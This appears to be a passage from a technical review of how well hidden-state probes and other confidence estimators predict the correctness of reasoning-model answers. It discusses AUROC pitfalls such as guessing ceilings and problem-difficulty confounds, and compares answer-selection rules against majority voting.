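Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, built a benchmark of 347,496 reasoning traces from six open-weight reasoning models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. They trained the estimators on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The nearly 52,000 test questions came from six other datasets in the same fields: MATH, FinQA (finance), MedMCQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), MMLU-Pro and BBH (general reasoning). They graded multiple-choice answers by string matching and open-ended answers with GPT-5-nano.

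These are the results for some of the main methods, averaged over test datasets and models:

| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Adapted Zhang and colleagues probe | Hidden state of one chunk | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Token-probability network | Token statistics for every chunk | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Convolutional network | Hidden states of every chunk | 0.653 | 0.165 |
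| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Hidden states of every chunk | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Text encoder (ETTIN) | Text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text encoder with chunk structure (ETTIN-HGA) | Text of the trace | 0.670 | 0.148 |

The best estimators use only the text. They beat the best hidden-state method by about 0.01 AUROC, which is small compared with the variation between models. This still matters in practice because a text-based estimator needs no access to activations, so it works on any model that shows its reasoning. The result also fits Subhnil and colleagues' finding that a handful of text features did nearly as well as their probe.

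Zhang and colleagues' probe probably scored lower than it could have because of how the benchmark used it. The benchmark took the score from the first chunk to pass a threshold, or from the last chunk if none did. That rule suits early stopping, but it can give a very misleading score for the final answer, since the model may later abandon the answer in that first chunk. Methods that use every chunk did better, and the more elaborate ones did little better than a simple convolutional network.

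Khanmohammadi and colleagues' table hardly supports their central conclusion that there is a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration. The text encoder with chunk structure has the lowest calibration error, and its AUROC is within 0.002 of the best.

All the AUROCs are low, which may be due to truncated traces as well as unfamiliar datasets. The researchers capped traces at 4,096 tokens. This must have cut off many of them, since Qwen3-8B averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 in Althoubi's study, where the limit was eight times as high. An estimator that does well on unfinished reasoning may not be the best one for complete traces. The benchmark also leaves out agreement because of the compute it requires, so it can't show whether any of these methods beats repeated sampling.

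### The guessing ceiling on multiple-choice tests

On multiple-choice questions, even an ideal signal can't reach an AUROC of 1, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi works out the limit. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, which gives

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

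An ideal signal scores every known answer above every wrong one. It cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so a lucky guess outscores a wrong answer only half the time. A fraction $K/a$ of the right answers are known and the other $(1-K)c/a$ are lucky, so the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}.$$

The ceiling is 1 minus half the share of right answers that were lucky guesses. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, counting only responses that named one of the four options. With $c = 0.25$, $K$ is 0.136/0.75, or about 0.18. Lucky guesses then make up 53% of its right answers, and the ceiling is 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605, which is only 21% of the way from chance (0.5) to a perfect score of 1, but about 45% of the way from chance to the ceiling.

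The same limit applies to a correctness probe, because when a model makes a pure guess, its hidden states contain no information about whether the guess is right. The limit does not apply to a reward model, which may have learned the answer even if the first model has not.

Guessing explains much less for stronger models. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on has a ceiling of 0.902 on GPQA-Diamond, and agreement scored 0.742. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the ceiling is 0.989, but agreement scored only 0.723, compared with 0.852 for the same model with reasoning off. Repeated mistakes explain the 0.723 better than luck does.

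Repeated mistakes also weaken the formula. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower the true ceiling, since a model that can rule out two options gets more lucky guesses, but a tempting wrong option raises the ceiling by making lucky guesses rarer. GPQA-Diamond consists of questions that most non-experts got wrong, so a model that doesn't know the answer may be right less than a quarter of the time. If Gemma-3-12B were right on only 10% of the questions it doesn't know, lucky guesses would make up 18% of its right answers and the ceiling would be 0.91. Agreement would then look like a weak signal after all.

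## Does the probe recognise a correct answer or an easy problem?

Lucky guesses lower a signal's AUROC, but differences in difficulty between problems raise it. Most correct answers come from easy problems and most wrong ones from hard problems, so a score that only separates easy from hard will usually rank a correct answer above a wrong one. A probe may therefore have a high AUROC because it detects how hard the problem is, even if it detects nothing about the attempt.

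### Splitting the AUROC

Some of the correct-wrong pairs behind a pooled AUROC come from a single problem and the rest from two different problems. If $\lambda$ is the share that come from a single problem, the pooled AUROC splits into

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

A problem $q$ with $c_q$ correct and $w_q$ wrong traces supplies $c_q w_q$ same-problem pairs, so

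$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_q c_q w_q}{\left(\sum_q c_q\right)\left(\sum_q w_q\right)}.$$

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two problems and ten traces for each. The model gets nine traces right on the first problem and one on the second. Every trace of the first problem scores 1 and every trace of the second scores 0. There are ten correct and ten wrong traces, which makes 100 pairs:

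| Correct trace from | Wrong trace from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | Problem 1 | 9 | All tie |
| Problem 2 | Problem 2 | 9 | All tie |
| Problem 1 | Problem 2 | 81 | All in the right order |
| Problem 2 | Problem 1 | 1 | In the wrong order |

With ties counting as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 18 × ½)/100 = 0.9. But the 18 pairs that share a problem all tie, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5, as it is for any score that depends only on the problem.

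With many problems, ranking within problems has almost no effect on the pooled AUROC. If each of $N$ problems has the same number of traces, $\lambda$ is at most $1/N$, with equality only when the model has the same success rate on every problem. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, at most 0.2% of pairs share a problem, so going from random to perfect ranking within problems would raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.001.

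With one trace per problem, no correct trace can be paired with a wrong trace from the same problem, so $\lambda$ is zero and the within-problem AUROC cannot be measured. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that a high AUROC from such data cannot by itself show that a probe has information about the attempt, since difficulty alone could produce it. Researchers with such data can at most test whether the probe beats a prediction made from the question alone.

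### A prediction after four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, by Joey David, uses this one-trace design. David had Qwen3-8B attempt 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems once each, always taking its most probable next token. A linear probe read the last-layer hidden states of the most recent four tokens at various points in the reasoning. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was already about 0.84. A baseline that combined next-token entropy with length reached at most 0.59.

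David concludes that the model assesses its own chance of success within a few tokens, but the study's design makes problem difficulty a strong alternative explanation for the probe's result. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so about 73% of its correct answers were on easy problems and 82% of its wrong answers were on hard ones. A score based only on whether a problem was in the easy or hard group would have an AUROC of (0.73 + 0.82)/2, or about 0.77.

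David also calculated the AUROC for each group separately. After four tokens, it was 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones, so the probe uses more information than the easy/hard label. But each group covers two of MATH's five difficulty levels and a range of topics, so some of its problems are still much harder than others, and the AUROC still compares correct answers to some problems with incorrect answers to different ones.

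The labels may also partly reflect length. David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. Only about 620 answers were wrong, so many of them may have been unfinished attempts. If so, the probe was partly predicting whether a problem has a short solution, which depends largely on the question.

### A score that never reads the trace

Bulut measured how high an AUROC problem difficulty alone can produce. Bulut scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 answers to 91,573 problems by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt was right. This score uses neither the question nor the trace, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes. The same method reached 0.917 on 64 GPQA-Diamond questions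 with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B.

Nobody could use this score on a new problem, because it requires graded attempts at that problem. It serves only as a baseline for probes, and a slightly low one, because it ranks every wrong attempt above every correct attempt at the same problem. For example, if nine of ten attempts are right, each correct attempt scores 8/9 and the wrong one scores 9/9. The score does this well overall despite ranking those pairs in the wrong order.

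### The same probe within problems

Bulut then rebuilt David's experiment using a public collection of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, which makes it possible to compare attempts at the same problem. Bulut ran these traces through a compressed copy of the model to obtain the hidden states, trained a probe like David's, and tested it only on problems it had not been trained on. With eight traces per problem pooled across problems, the AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, almost the same as David's 0.84.

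Bulut then scored the same probe by comparing only attempts at the same problem, using all 256 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. The AUROC fell to 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is indistinguishable from chance. The same was true at the nine later positions Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens. These averages weight each problem by its number of wrong answers. Weighting by the number of pairs, as in the formula above, gives 0.515 after four tokens, which is also consistent with chance.

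The rebuilt probe's pooled AUROC dropped to 0.586 after 16 tokens and to about 0.55 after 32, whereas David's stayed around 0.8 for roughly 100 tokens. Bulut suggests that the earliest hidden states still reflect the prompt, and do so less as the model writes. That would explain the rebuilt probe's drop but not why David's AUROC stayed high. The two probes were trained on different models, which may explain the difference. David's 512-token limit may also matter, because a probe could keep predicting which traces would finish in time. The rebuild is good evidence that a pooled AUROC of 0.85 after four tokens can come entirely from problem difficulty, but it is weaker evidence about what David's probe detected later in the trace.

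A probe trained on many problems mixed together might also miss a weak signal about individual attempts, because separating easy problems from hard ones reduces its training loss much more. Bulut checked this after seeing the main results. Subtracting each problem's average hidden state from all its traces removes the differences between problems, so a probe trained on what remains can only learn what distinguishes attempts at the same problem. This probe was still at chance after four tokens. Its within-problem AUROC reached 0.556 after 32 tokens and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

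Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems to see whether any single problem had a signal. Three did, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 after four tokens. The 0.78 result is barely convincing, since the best of the 22 problems reached as much as 0.76 when Bulut shuffled the labels. In the two clearer cases, the wrong traces were four to six times shorter than the right ones. The model had answered almost without reasoning in those wrong traces, and their opening tokens already differed from those of the right traces.

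These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers, so they make up 4% of an average weighted by wrong answers, compared with 14% if every problem counted equally. The average can therefore be close to 0.5 even if wrong answers are easy to predict on a few problems, as long as those problems have few wrong answers.

Bulut's other test used new traces from two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. A baseline that used the problem's difficulty level, topic and simple text statistics, along with the model's name, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, some from hidden states, raised it to 0.85. With only 33 test cases, the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so this test can't rule out a moderate benefit.

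### Evidence for a signal about the attempt

Bulut's main results are about the start of the reasoning. Xi and colleagues' probe reads the last token before the final answer, and it does contain some information about individual attempts. They calculated its within-problem AUROC on the factual questions for which ten traces included both right and wrong answers. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

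| Benchmark | Mixed questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within | Agreement rate, within | Stated confidence, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| All four | 1,019 | – | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |

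For Ministral-3-8B, the overall within-problem figures were 0.637 for the probe, 0.669 for the agreement rate and 0.544 for stated confidence. The probe is clearly above chance on both models, but far below its pooled scores. It roughly matches the agreement rate while using one trace instead of ten. This helps someone who has run the model once, but not someone choosing among ten traces, who has already generated them all.

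A signal unrelated to the quality of the reasoning can also separate attempts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, tests Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, on synthetic logic questions with the answers true, false or unknown. A probe read the first 48 tokens of each response, and Kirin left out responses that had stated an answer by then.

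On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a better baseline also used facts about each question, such as the length of the proof required. This baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the interval for that gain just included zero.

Kirin then compared right and wrong responses to the same question. The probe gave the right response the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Difficulty can't explain this result, but the timing of the answers explains most of it. When Kirin scored all 237 available pairs, the wrong response stated its answer first in 185 of them. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining 52 pairs was 52%, close to chance. The probe seems to have mainly detected that the model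 was about to answer too soon, as in the short failures on Bulut's two problems.

The information was also visible in the text. A simple classifier that weighted the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. On GSM8K, where early answers were not a sign of failure, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly. On the logic task with a related version of the model, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, though both intervals are also consistent with a modest signal.

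### Where the signal appears in a trace

Zhou and colleagues used far more data to measure how information about the problem and about the attempt develops over a trace. They sampled 512 traces from each of five reasoning models for every problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. They calculated token certainty from next-token probabilities rather than with a trained probe. Their main measure was the gap in log-probability between the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the trace.

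This score ranked the correct trace above the incorrect one in 58.3% of pairs from the same problem and 80.1% of pairs from different problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost identical to the second figure, because 99.05% of all pairs came from different problems.

To find which part of a trace is informative, they averaged certainty over only part of each trace. The within-problem column below weights all problems equally. The last column gives the chance that, of two problems with different success rates, the one the model solves more often has the higher average certainty.

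| Part of the trace | Within-problem AUROC | Ranking of problems |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Whole trace | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The first 1,000 tokens are nearly as good as the whole trace for ranking problems, but they contain no detectable information about which attempt at a problem will succeed. That information comes towards the end of the trace. The within-problem AUROC was highest, at 0.651, when the probe used only the last 5% of each trace. This signal doesn't depend on the answer's own tokens, since the AUROC was still 0.628 for the last 1,000 tokens with the answer removed.

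The probe ranks problems better than it ranks traces within a problem, partly because the data include problems that a model always or never solves. When Zhou and colleagues kept only problems with both right and wrong traces, the whole-trace figure for ranking problems fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The difference from the within-problem AUROC of 0.615 was then too small to be statistically clear. The whole-trace within-problem AUROC also varied widely between models. It was 0.674 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B.

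### Do probes near the answer do better?

These results suggest a reply to Bulut. Four tokens into a trace, a probe can detect little about the attempt because it has hardly begun. Zhang and colleagues' probe reads hidden states just after the model reaches an answer. By then the trace may contain an arithmetic slip, a failed check or two methods that agree, and the hidden states could reflect any of these. Bulut accepts that the result may differ at such positions, but predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem comparison would substantially reduce the published scores.

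The evidence from late positions partly supports both sides. Within problems, Xi and colleagues' probe and Zhou and colleagues' measure of certainty in the last tokens both perform above chance, unlike Bulut's early probe. But their AUROCs are only about 0.65, far below the pooled values of 0.8 to 0.95 that make probes look impressive. Neither study tests the reply directly, because Xi and colleagues used factual questions, where a trace offers less to check than a calculation does, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a probe.

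Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this question in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained linear probes on the last token of complete solutions to MATH-500 problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, which is not a reasoning model, the probe's AUROC was about 0.95 on 200 new problems with one solution each. They concluded that models detect their own errors internally. To control for difficulty, they sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's error scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

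In four models without reasoning training, wrong solutions had higher error scores on average than right ones. The paper's table gives differences of 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, although its text gives 0.55 to 0.83. If the scores for right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width, the table's figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. Each estimate uses only 13 to 24 problems that had both right and wrong solutions.

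For the one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the within-problem difference was −0.30 standard deviations, which is in the wrong direction, though the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.852. Only 14 problems had mixed results, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues reasonably attribute the result to the small number of problems, but their claim about reasoning models still has no within-problem support.

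Comparing steps within a single trace also holds the problem fixed. Subhnil and colleagues looked at their probe's scores around the step where a mid-trace failure lost its last reasonable chance of success. In the 8B model, the score was lower at that step than at similarly positioned steps in the same trace. Difficulty cannot explain this drop, because the problem is the same throughout. They detected no such difference in the 4B model, for which they had about a tenth as many failures to compare.

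None of these studies measures how well a probe trained at answer positions in long mathematical traces separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem. That test would settle the question, and it would need several hundred problems that a reasoning model solves only some of the time. Zhang and colleagues' data already contain right and wrong answers to the same problem, but many of them come from a single trace. A probe could rank those by how far the reasoning has progressed, so the comparison should use final answers from separate traces.

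Length would need a separate baseline, since wrong attempts at a problem tend to be longer than right ones. It would also help to train a late probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state. All the late probes described above were trained on a mix of problems, so their within-problem scores may understate how much information about correctness the hidden states contain.

### Why a difficulty signal is still useful

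Deciding which answers to trust means comparing answers to different problems, so a score that measures only difficulty can help identify many of the wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems once each, with a 90% chance of success on half of them and a 10% chance on the rest. A score that only separates the two groups has an AUROC of 0.9. Sending the 500 low-scoring answers to a human checker would catch about 450 of the 500 wrong ones. About 90% of the unchecked answers would be right, compared with 50% of the whole set. The remaining 50 or so errors would be missed because the score cannot separate right from wrong answers among the easy problems.

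For this purpose, a pooled AUROC on one trace per problem is the right measure, and controlling for difficulty would hide much of what makes the score useful. But the AUROC depends on the mix of problems, and David's probe had a lower one on the easy and hard groups separately than on both together. Someone whose problems are all about equally hard should expect a lower AUROC than a probe gets on a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty.

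Averaging the probe's scores across attempts at the same question can even improve calibration. Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the probe's scores, and in one variant they gave every trace the average score for its question. On the three factual benchmarks not used in training, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen3-14B and from about 0.14 to 0.09 for Ministral-3-8B. The differences between traces seem to have been mostly noise for estimating how likely an answer was to be right.

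If the probe's useful signal is problem difficulty, a predictor that reads only the question might be enough, and it could run before the model starts reasoning. Kirin tested this on the second set of logic questions by adding the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the baseline. Reading the first 48 tokens of the response still raised the AUROC from 0.709 to 0.758, so the start of the reasoning provided a little information beyond what was in the prompt.

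Kirin also found that accepting only the 70% of answers that scored highest gave 92.6% accuracy with a probe that read the reasoning up to the final-answer line, and 88.4% with surface features such as length and token probabilities. But when the baseline included the agreement among four finished responses, their length and their token probabilities, adding the probe on the first 48 tokens made no measurable difference to which answers to accept. An early difficulty signal is most useful before those responses exist, when it can help decide whether to generate them.

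## Can a probe choose the right answer when the majority is wrong?

When several finished traces for one problem disagree, a probe can help choose between them only if it detects something about each attempt beyond the problem's difficulty, which is the same for all of them. Late probes do pick up some of this information, but the within-problem AUROC of Xi and colleagues' probe was only about 0.65. Whether a signal of that strength can beat a majority vote depends partly on the rule that turns the scores into an answer.

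### Four ways to use the same scores

In the invented example of eight traces, five traces give the wrong answer 113, two give the correct answer 131, and one gives 97. Four selection rules lead to these results:

| Rule | 113 (wrong) | 131 (correct) | 97 (wrong) | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 5 votes | 2 votes | 1 vote | 113 |
| Top-score selection | 0.50 at best | 0.80 at best | 0.20 | 131 |
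| Probe-weighted voting | 2.00 in total | 1.50 in total | 0.20 | 113 |
| Vote among the top three traces | 1 vote | 2 votes | 0 votes | 131 |

The probe's within-problem AUROC is 1 in this example, yet the weighted vote returns the wrong answer. An answer's total weight is the number of traces that give it multiplied by their average score. Since five traces give 113 and two give 131, 131 wins only if its average score is more than 2.5 times that of 113. The average is 0.75 for 131 and 0.40 for 113, a ratio of about 1.9.

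AUROC doesn't measure this ratio. Squaring every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. But the total for 131 becomes 1.13 and the total for 113 becomes 0.83, so the correct answer, 131, wins. A weighted vote therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order.

Top-score selection uses only the order of the probe's scores, but it relies on a single trace. Suppose a probe has a within-problem AUROC of 0.65, and its scores for right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width. If two of eight traces are right and the other six share a wrong answer, the top-scoring trace is right about 44% of the time, while voting always fails. If six are right and two are wrong, the top-scoring trace is right about 88% of the time, while voting always succeeds. Top-score selection gains 44 points on the first kind of problem and loses 12 on the second, so it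 does worse than voting overall once the second kind is about four times as common, as it usually is for a strong model.

Filtering, which counts votes from only the highest-scoring traces, is a compromise between the two. The result depends on how many traces it keeps. In the example, the correct answer wins if filtering keeps the top two or three traces, ties with 113 if it keeps four, and loses if it keeps five or more.

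### Comparing a trace with past successes and failures

Some of the largest reported gains over voting come from a very simple method. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use the markers that reasoning models write at the start and end of their reasoning. They take the hidden state at both markers, in every layer, and subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}.$$

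They intend the subtraction to remove the influence of the prompt, so that the difference reflects what happened during the reasoning. They then average $\Delta h$ over 10,000 correct traces and, separately, over 10,000 wrong ones. These traces come from older AIME problems and the harder levels of MATH. The distance between a new trace and either average is

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert a_l - b_l \rVert,$$

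where $L$ is the number of layers, and $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the two vectors for layer $l$. To judge a single trace, CLUE checks which average is closer. To rank the traces for one problem, it sorts them by their distance to the average success and ignores the average failure. Liang and colleagues call the method training-free because it involves no gradient descent, but it still needs 20,000 graded traces.

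They sampled 64 traces per problem from three reasoning models and compared a plain vote over all 64 with four rules based on CLUE's ranking. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of problems solved, out of 30 for each year of AIME and 198 for GPQA:

| Model | Benchmark | Vote over 64 | Top trace | Vote of top 4 | Vote of top 8 | Vote of top 16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
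| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 17 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 23 |
| | AIME 2025 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| | GPQA | 88 | 92 | 87 | 93 | 88 | 166 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| | AIME 2025 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| | GPQA | 112 | 104 | 113 | 115 | 118 | 175 |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| | AIME 2025 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
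| | GPQA | 121 | 112 | 122 | 121 | 124 | about 188 |

Top-score selection beats majority voting in four of the nine comparisons, ties in two and loses in three. Its two largest losses are eight GPQA questions for Polaris-4B and nine for DeepSeek-8B. Voting among the top four loses twice, by one problem each time. Voting among the top eight or top 16 never loses. With the top 16, CLUE solves nine more problems than majority voting across the six AIME comparisons and nine more across the three GPQA comparisons.

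CLUE's headline result is for Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024, where it raises accuracy from 56.7% with majority voting to 70.0%, or from 17 problems to 21. Even if CLUE gained four problems and lost none, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.125. If it gained five and lost one, p would be 0.22.

The largest gain on GPQA is six questions, for Polaris-4B with the top 16. Liang and colleagues report only the totals, not the separate numbers of gains and losses. Six gains and no losses would give p = 0.03, but ten gains and four losses would give p = 0.18.

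The pattern across the table is better evidence than any single result. With the top 16, CLUE wins seven comparisons, ties two and loses none, which would give p = 0.016 if the nine comparisons were independent. The evidence is weaker than that, because the three models attempted the same problems and because the top 16 is the best of the four rules in the table. Filtering probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

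It is less clear that the benefit requires hidden states. Liang and colleagues also tested DeepConf, which uses the model's token probabilities. For DeepSeek-8B, the strongest model, DeepConf solved as many AIME problems as CLUE's top 16 in each year and one fewer GPQA question. For the two weaker models, DeepConf never beat plain voting and sometimes did much worse, so hidden states do seem to help with those models.

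The CLUE paper also doesn't compare its method with selecting traces by length. Wrong attempts at a problem tend to be longer than right ones, so a vote among the 16 shortest traces might achieve some of the same gain. Long and short traces may also end in different hidden states, so CLUE could be measuring length indirectly.

CLUE's accuracy on individual traces helps explain why Nemotron-1.5B benefits most on AIME 2024. CLUE classified 80.9% of Nemotron's traces on that benchmark correctly, compared with 55.0% for marking every trace wrong. For Polaris-4B, it classified 81.1% correctly, but marking every trace correct would have achieved 79.2%. In a separate experiment, when CLUE ranked traces from two models trained mainly by imitation, it barely matched majority voting or did worse.

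### Verifiers for shorter chains of thought

Two other hidden-state methods have been tested more thoroughly on models that write short solutions than on reasoning models. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, built LiLaVe, which reads the hidden states of the last 16 tokens of a solution at five layers, 80 states in all. A set of decision trees turns each state into a probability that the answer is correct, and LiLaVe averages the 80 probabilities. For each benchmark, the researchers trained LiLaVe on answers to 1,000 questions. They sampled the answers at several temperatures so that the same question often had both right and wrong answers.

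The researchers tested LiLaVe mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model. On MATH-500, LiLaVe's pooled AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the model's own rating of its answer and 0.67 for token probabilities. They then sampled up to 16 solutions per question on four sets of mathematics problems and compared choosing the top-scoring solution, weighted voting and plain voting.

Weighted voting did best on all four problem sets. Its lead over plain voting was largest on MATH-500, but on two sets of grade-school problems it was small and shrank as the number of samples grew. The lead shrank partly because larger samples produce fewer close votes for the weights to change. If there are only two samples and they disagree, a plain vote has to pick at random, while a weighted vote picks the answer with the higher score. Such close votes are less common with 16 samples.

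Top-score selection was worse than weighted voting and, with more samples, worse than plain voting too. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution with a very high score. One such solution is enough to make top-score selection return a wrong answer, but in weighted voting it adds only one vote's weight to that answer. They also used LiLaVe to decide when voting was needed, which saves compute but doesn't help choose between finished traces.

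A newer method trains the probe specifically for selection. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, split each solution into steps and take the last-layer hidden state at the end of each one. A small transformer with about 2 million parameters reads these states and gives the whole solution a score $s$. For each training problem, let $P$ be the set of correct solutions and $N$ the set of wrong ones. The loss is

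$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N}\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right).$$

The loss is small when correct solutions score well above wrong ones. Every pair in the sum comes from the same problem, so a score that reflects only the problem's difficulty is the same for both solutions and can't reduce the loss. A probe trained with an ordinary loss, however, can also reduce that loss by detecting difficulty.

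Training on pairs helped a little. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, it gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.687 for the ordinary loss. The top-scoring solution out of eight was correct 85.9% of the time instead of 83.9%. On MATH-500, the AUROC rose from 0.587 to 0.620, but accuracy hardly changed.

Most of Li and Zhu's experiments use Qwen3 models with reasoning off, and none of them includes majority voting. They compare HSRM with another verifier, which has about 55 million parameters and reads only the text. HSRM matched or beat it in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. HSRM also beat the best of several simple scores, such as length and token probability, in 12 of the 16, tied in two and lost in two. Its average lead over the best simple score was only about 0.6 points, but Li and Zhu picked that score for each combination after seeing the results, which favored the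 simple scores.

HSRM still often picks a wrong solution when a correct one is available. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight solutions to each MATH-500 problem, at least one was right on 87.1% of the problems, but the one HSRM scored highest was right on only 56.8%. With the Qwen3 models, going from eight solutions to 64 raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500.

Li and Zhu also ran a smaller experiment with reasoning on, which is the closest available test of a late probe on long mathematical traces. The probe worked better when it used only hidden states from after the reasoning, where the model writes up its answer, than when it used the whole trace. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the within-problem AUROC was 0.884 with the final part and 0.672 with the whole trace. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 0.736 and 0.669. Li and Zhu's explanation is that hidden states from the middle of the reasoning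 may reflect mistakes that the model later corrects.

An AUROC of 0.884 is much higher than the 0.65 that Xi and colleagues found on factual questions. But the accuracies and their standard deviations are consistent with three training runs on 100 problems, and probably few of those problems had both right and wrong traces. The better ranking also barely affected accuracy, which for Qwen3-4B was 87.0% with the final part of the trace and 86.3% with the whole trace.

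These methods are appealing in practice because they need little extra computation. A verifier that reads text must process every solution again, sometimes with billions of parameters, whereas HSRM uses hidden states that the model has already computed. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) put a small verifier of this kind into a system for phones, where a model can write several traces in parallel with little extra delay. ReProbe, by Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026), also uses small transformers, but it scores each reasoning step. Li and Zhu describe it as a tool for guiding a search, so its scores can influence which steps the model pursues before there are any finished answers to vote on.

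### A near tie on factual questions

Xi and colleagues tested top-score selection with the same probe that was much better calibrated than stated confidence. For each factual question, they returned the answer from the trace with the highest probe score. Accuracy was nearly the same as with majority voting, whichever layer the probe read and however many traces they sampled. The two methods also nearly tied when the researchers extended the test to 32 traces per question, with both of their reasoning models and all four benchmarks. Both methods remained far below pass@N, so the traces often contained a correct answer that neither method chose.

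The probe didn't choose better answers than majority voting, even though its pooled AUROC was much higher than the agreement rate's. This is as one would expect, since the two had about the same within-problem AUROC.

Xi and colleagues also tested weighted voting, using the version of Qwen3-14B that they had fine-tuned to state the probe's scores. With 16 traces per TriviaQA question, weighting each vote by stated confidence was 1.3 points more accurate than choosing the most confident trace (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3) and 0.5 points more accurate than plain voting (95% interval −0.1 to 1.0). This agrees with Piotrowski and colleagues' finding that scores are more useful for weighting votes than for picking a single trace.

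### Why weighting rarely changes a vote

Althoubi's study has the largest set of comparisons with plain voting, using eight traces per problem. Althoubi weighted votes by six signals, one at a time: the "last-token probe", the entropy of the answer tokens, their probability, trace length, agreement and the number of hedging words. A seventh method combined all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Only five had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, while chance alone would produce up to 14.

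The weighted vote and the plain vote chose the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 cases. In the remaining 1,010 cases, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those 1,010, weighting added a net total of about 130 correct answers, raising accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

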